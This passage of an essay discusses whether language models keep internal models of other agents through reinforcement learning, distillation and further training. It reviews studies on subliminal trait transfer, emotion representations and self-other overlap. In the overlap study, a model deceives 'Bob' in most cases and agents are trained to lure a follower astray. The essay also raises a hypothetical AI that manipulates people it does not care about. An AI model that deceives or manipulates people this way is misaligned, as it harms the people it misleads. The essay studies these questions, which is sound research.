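Reinforcement learning also leaves many weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models and seven training methods, and found that only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. These changes could still affect models of other agents, because 5 per cent of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million, and the changes were spread over nearly every part of the network.

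Rounding may also cause a weight that has moved slightly to be recorded as unchanged. In the bfloat16 format, values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight of that size has to move by about 0.00003 before its recorded value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, that takes about 30 steps in the same direction.

Neither finding was about theory of mind, and both concern fairly short training. Some alignment researchers think that light post-training mostly strengthens or weakens existing circuits, but that extensive reinforcement learning will build new ones. Others reply that current methods for looking inside networks can't distinguish a new circuit from an old one put to new use.

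Behavioural evidence is mixed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts at each problem, but their pretrained versions solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that training had only made good answers more frequent. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it solved some problems its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

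New circuits damage old ones only if they overwrite weights that both use, which becomes more likely the longer training runs. Weight decay alone would take millions of steps to erase the old circuits at Llama 2's settings. Marks and colleagues' theory, *the persona selection model*, leaves open whether models will stay persona-like as reinforcement learning grows. In a forum discussion of the theory, a commenter points to *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which training for agency eventually uses more computing power than pretraining did. If that happens, experiments with a few thousand steps will be a poor guide to what survives.

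### Distillation

Distillation is a much harsher test than any of these. A new network, the student, learns only to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit the teacher's circuits, so a capacity that never shows in the outputs has no obvious way to reach it. A teacher that solves equations might still represent what people believe, but reproducing its solutions would not require the student to do the same.

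Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with the skills they had suppressed. They trained a student with random weights to imitate the network that lacked the skill, as they had done with the skilled network. The two imitators behaved alike, but only the originally skilled one still had the ability hidden inside it. When the student was later trained on examples of the skill, it learned about as slowly as a network that had never had it.

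In practice, many student models are pretrained before distillation. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into several smaller models that had already learned from human text. Such a student can have its own model of people, regardless of what the teacher's outputs leave out.

A student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs reveal nothing about it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The effect also varies between models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats,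 because no other open model showed such a preference reliably.

A short calculation explains why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

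step = η Jᵀ J d

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = η |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and it points at least partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. If the two networks started from unrelated weights, the difference between them would be large, and the approximation would fail.

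Cloud and colleagues showed that abilities, as well as preferences, can pass from one network to another in this way. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. They then trained a second network, the student, which had the same starting weights as the first, to copy only the extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of the digits, while guessing would have scored 10 per cent.

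By the same logic, a cook that copied another cook's solo work might pick up some of the other's ability to track partners, provided both started from the same weights and the other cook's outputs still carried some trace of what it had learned with partners. A cook that started from different weights would probably learn only how to make soup.

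## Whether models of others can be separated from the network's other machinery

A cook that works alone still has to estimate its own speed. If it uses the same weights to estimate its partners' speed, solo training would maintain both abilities.

In the belief experiments by Steele and colleagues, the value slot is probably shared machinery, and the router that selects the believed colour is probably separate. The network uses the value slot to answer questions about both belief and reality, so training on plain facts would preserve it. That training would not use the router.

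Shared machinery also matters to anyone who wants an AI without models of humans, because removing it would damage whatever else the network uses it for.

### Predicting a mind without imitating it

People seem to model others with much of the same machinery they use for their own thoughts and feelings. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Sympathetic Minds*, argues that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch in a lifetime, so people predict others by putting their own brains into a similar state, which he calls empathy. He distinguishes this from sympathy, which is feeling pleased when someone else is pleased and hurting when they hurt. He suggests that sympathy was a short evolutionary step from empathy because the mirroring was already there.

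An AI could model another mind without using its own machinery or mixing the results with its own state. A brain can't quickly rewire itself, but a computer can run a second program for the other mind, with different algorithms. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants only paperclips has to deal with people to get them. It would treat them as complicated machines with levers, and might display a smile because smiles influence people.

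This shows that an artificial mind could model others separately, but a trained network may not do so. It can't load a new program for each new partner. Whatever it can compute must already be in its weights, where gradient descent put it in small steps, building on what was useful at the time. Language models also begin by modeling others, and if Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant is one more character, the network uses its models of others to produce the Assistant.

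### A value that spills over

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, expects overlap by default and expects it to affect what a learner wants. His learner has a world model, which learns to represent what is going on, and a reward model, which learns to predict how much reward each situation will bring. The reward model can learn only from rewards the learner has received.

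A good world model uses the same concept of eating whoever is eating, so its activity for "I eat" is similar to its activity for "Ahmed eats". A reward model that gives similar values to similar activity will then give some value to Ahmed eating. The learner therefore has a reason to feed Ahmed, although all its rewards came from feeding itself.

Millidge argues for the overlap on the grounds that a network with one set of concepts for itself and another for everybody else would need at best twice the storage and twice the data. (Networks can store far more than a genome, so the data probably matter more.) He also points to rats, which will forgo food if the lever that delivers it gives another rat a painful shock.

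### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning separates situations that have different consequences, even if they look alike. For example, tofu and feta are both foods, look similar, and can be picked up with a fork. But liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta, because the two taste different and adults have formed a separate opinion of each.

"I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" both describe someone eating tofu, but they differ in what they mean for me. If I eat tofu, I taste it, feel full and ought to chew, whereas if Ahmed eats it, I taste nothing and stay hungry. A world model has to distinguish the two cases to predict well, and a reward model can then give them different values.

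Byrnes concedes that there will be some spillover at first. A child who loves tofu may like the look of the first feta she sees, until she tastes it. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, until its reward model corrects the mistake.

A small calculation shows how the correction works and when it fails. Suppose a reward model has a weight *a* for tofu being eaten by anyone and a weight *b* for the eater being me. My meal then has a value of *a* + *b*, and Ahmed's has a value of *a*. My meals bring me a reward of 10, and Ahmed's bring me nothing. If both weights start at zero and I always eat alone, each meal raises them equally until both reach 5. Ahmed's meal now has a value of 5, which is Millidge's spillover. Then Ahmed moves in and we take turns eating, starting with me. Each meal moves the weights involved by a tenth of the error.

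| Meals each | Value of my meal | Value of Ahmed's meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

So Byrnes is right about a learner that keeps training on what other people's meals do for it. But if Ahmed never moves in, the first row will always describe the learner. It trains only on my meals, so plain gradient descent has no error to correct.

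Weight decay can even bring the spillover back. Suppose Ahmed moves out after the hundredth meal. My meals still require a + b to be about 10, and the smallest weights that achieve this are equal, so decay slowly pulls *a* and *b* back towards 5 each. In this tiny model, disuse gradually removes the distinction between self and other. I know of no reason to expect a large network to behave exactly this way, but the example does mean we can't safely assume that an unused model of another person is separate from the network's other machinery.

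One of Byrnes's readers suggested that circumstances could sustain the spillover. Small children depend on their parents, so a parent's well-being predicts the child's own rewards. Byrnes answered that people drop such lessons once they stop being true. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he drove without hesitation once he was old enough. If he is right, a once-useful motive fades after the situation changes, but only in a learner whose new experience contradicts the old value.

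A reader of Millidge's essay argued that a flinch at someone else's pain might survive evolution because it does almost no harm. But changing one's plans to avoid the flinch, as the rats do when they give up food, lowers the reward, so the reader thought gradient descent should remove that behavior. The reader concluded that human empathy needs its own evolved drive, which an AI would lack. Millidge largely agreed, and said that what gets built on the basic overlap would depend on training.

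The first half of that comment also applies to gradient descent. If a flinch never changes an action, the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero, so plain gradient descent does not change it.

### Losing the motive and losing the model

By the hundredth meal, the learner places almost no value on Ahmed's dinner, but it can still tell who is eating, because otherwise it couldn't value the two meals differently. Training has nearly removed the motive but kept the representation it depended on.

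Yudkowsky, Millidge and Byrnes agree that an agent can model other minds without caring about them. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker predicts people well and cares nothing for them. Millidge expects any sufficiently capable world model to represent other minds because doing so improves prediction, and he compares an agent with that ability and no empathy to the classic psychopath. Byrnes thinks that simulating other people arises by default but caring about them does not, and that the simulation can accompany any motive, including a torturer's. He also expects the overlap in meaning between representations of oneself and of others to last, because the neurons that encode tofu and its associations are useful whoever is eating it.

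One of his readers gave a milder example than torture. When this reader wins a game with a last-minute comeback, he pictures his opponent's dismay and chuckles. His model of the opponent may be excellent, but he feels the opposite of the emotion he is modelling.

A network that stops helping others may therefore still understand them just as well. A cook that was first rewarded for its partner's soups as well as its own, and later only for its own, might stop passing onions across the counter but still predict its partner's moves. However, losing the motive to help removes one use for its model of the partner, and whether the model survives depends on what else uses it.

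Even a response that seems to be missing may only be suppressed. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study in which Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents at first responded with empathy to people from both groups, but the response to the other group was then suppressed. In the terms used earlier for networks, that response was still present but used less.

### Other people's emotions and the Assistant's

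The best evidence of sharing in a large language model comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

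These directions came from stories about characters, but they also tracked emotion in conversations. At the end of a user's message they mostly reflected the user's emotion, and just before the reply they reflected the emotion of the reply the Assistant was about to give. The two readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so the model wasn't simply copying the user's emotion.

The directions also affected what the Assistant chose. The researchers gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Pushing the model's activations towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. Pushing them towards "hostile" lowered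 the rating by 303.

If the Assistant's preferences depend on the same directions as a character's feelings, training that never mentions a character could still keep those directions in use, and so help preserve them. It would also be hard to remove them without changing the Assistant.

The shared part here is a vocabulary of emotions, which is less than a model of somebody's mind. Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that continuously tracked one character's emotional state. When a text mentioned a person again, the model seemed to look up that person's emotion anew. They also report distinct representations for the current speaker's emotions and for other speakers' emotions. Training could therefore ruin the model's ability to connect an emotion with the right person while leaving the vocabulary intact.

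The directions also do not always match what the person feels. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active on the user's words. The user was not frightened, and the direction reflected a danger that the user had missed.

### Damaging theory of mind alone

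A more direct test of separability is to damage a network's theory of mind and see what else breaks. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, did this in several open models:

1. They estimated how strongly the loss on false-belief problems depended on each weight, using the square of its slope.
2. They picked the most sensitive weights, leaving out those that also mattered for predicting ordinary web text.
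3. They replaced each chosen weight with the average of the unchosen weights in the same matrix.

Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the weights, about 80,000 in a model of 8 billion, substantially lowered theory-of-mind scores. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and changing random weights had no such effect. So far this looks like a small module for theory of mind.

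But the damaged models also got worse at repeating a passage they had just read, especially a long one, and most of them did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wu and colleagues traced this to the way the models encode the positions of words. The damage disrupted that encoding, which made the attention heads worse at finding the right place in a text. Following a false-belief story requires this ability, because the reader has to find who saw what, and the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced are searches of this kind. Many other tasks require it too. For example, a model trained on program code has to find where a variable got its value, so that training would favor keeping these weights.

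The method may exaggerate how much machinery is shared. Many abilities probably depend on the weights that most affect any one of them, so the method could miss weights that serve only beliefs but have a smaller effect. The researchers also reported the most damaging setting for each model, which makes the effect look larger. They found no such set of weights in models that encode position differently, and one of these, Jamba-1.5-Mini, improved on the theory-of-mind tests after the change.

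### Training overlap into a network

Some researchers hope to make AI systems honest by increasing self-other overlap, the extent to which a network uses the same internal activity for itself and for other agents. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) increased it in Mistral 7B Instruct in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

In the main test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal the same expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asked where to look, the original model sent him to the wrong room 95.2 per cent of the time.

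The researchers then fine-tuned the model on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model wanted to steal something and had to suggest a room to itself, and in the other, Bob wanted to steal something and the model had to suggest a room to him. The loss was the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts, so training pushed it to treat Bob's case like its own. Afterwards it deceived Bob 15.9 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs. The difference in internal activity between such pairs fell by more than half, while the model's score on a general test of conversation quality barely changed.

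| Scenario | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglar Bob | 95.2% | 15.9% |
| Burglar Bob, reworded in seven ways (average) | 77.9% | 14.5% |
| Treasure hunt | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| Escape room | 100% | 94.6% |

The last row makes it hard to believe that the model had come to see other people's interests as its own. An escape room with a hidden key poses much the same choice as a house with a hidden espresso machine, yet the model still deceived Bob almost every time. It may have learned mainly how to answer questions worded like those in its training. Some of its honest answers also included odd explanations. In one, it sent Bob to the right room but added that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead others.

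Carauleanu and colleagues also trained agents in a simple simulated world. A blue agent had information about which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent lacked it and followed the blue one. Some blue agents earned a reward for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark, while others had no incentive to deceive. Without any overlap training, the honest agents showed more overlap than the deceptive ones. Overlap measured over at least 500 episodes was enough to classify every agent correctly as honest or deceptive.

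In this experiment, overlap meant that the blue agent's activity was similar whether or not the red agent was in view. An honest agent can ignore its follower and walk straight to the goal, which would give it high overlap, but a deceiver has to watch the follower closely. High overlap could therefore be a sign that the agent has hardly any model of the other agent.

The researchers then trained a deceptive agent for overlap while still rewarding it for deceiving, and it came to behave much like an honest one. The overlap persisted despite this reward, but a term in the loss maintained it throughout training. They did not then remove that term and continue training. If Byrnes's argument is right, the overlap would shrink in such a test, at least where treating the other agent like oneself reduces the agent's reward.

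### Frog and Toad

Wyrick's master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), tracked overlap through training that did not directly reward it. Wyrick looked for artificial counterparts of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Small networks learned to play Frog in a game where Frog and Toad can advance only together. A player that runs out of energy gets stuck, and the other can share energy with it.

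Wyrick scored each neuron by how much its average activity rose when Frog was in trouble and how much it rose when Toad was, and took the smaller of the two:

score = min(rise for Frog, rise for Toad)

One neuron's activity averaged 0.003 when both were well, about 0.05 when Frog was in trouble and 0.039 when Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two rises, which is the one for Toad, at about 0.037. Averaging the scores of all neurons gives an index for the whole network.

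In the training run that Wyrick plots, the index peaked early, about when the network became competent, and then declined steadily while the loss continued to fall. This would be expected if the network first lumps Frog and Toad together and later separates them. Toad still mattered to the game during the decline, so the decline is evidence of how a model is refined while in use, with little bearing on what happens to one that is no longer used.

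This result may not even be evidence about self and other. The game's code uses the number 9 to mark trouble for either player, so a neuron that responds to nines would count as a mirror neuron. The neuron described above was most active, at 0.129, when both players were in trouble and the input contained two nines. The index also depends on the overall size of the activity, so it could fall without any change in how much the network shares between self and other.

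Judging by the weights, the strongest mirror neurons fed mainly into a neuron that made Frog leap ahead to save itself. Help for Toad came largely through neurons that distinguished Frog from Toad, though the mirror neurons contributed to one of the two routes. Wyrick did not confirm these roles by switching the neurons off. The networks had also learned all their moves, including when to help, from labelled examples.
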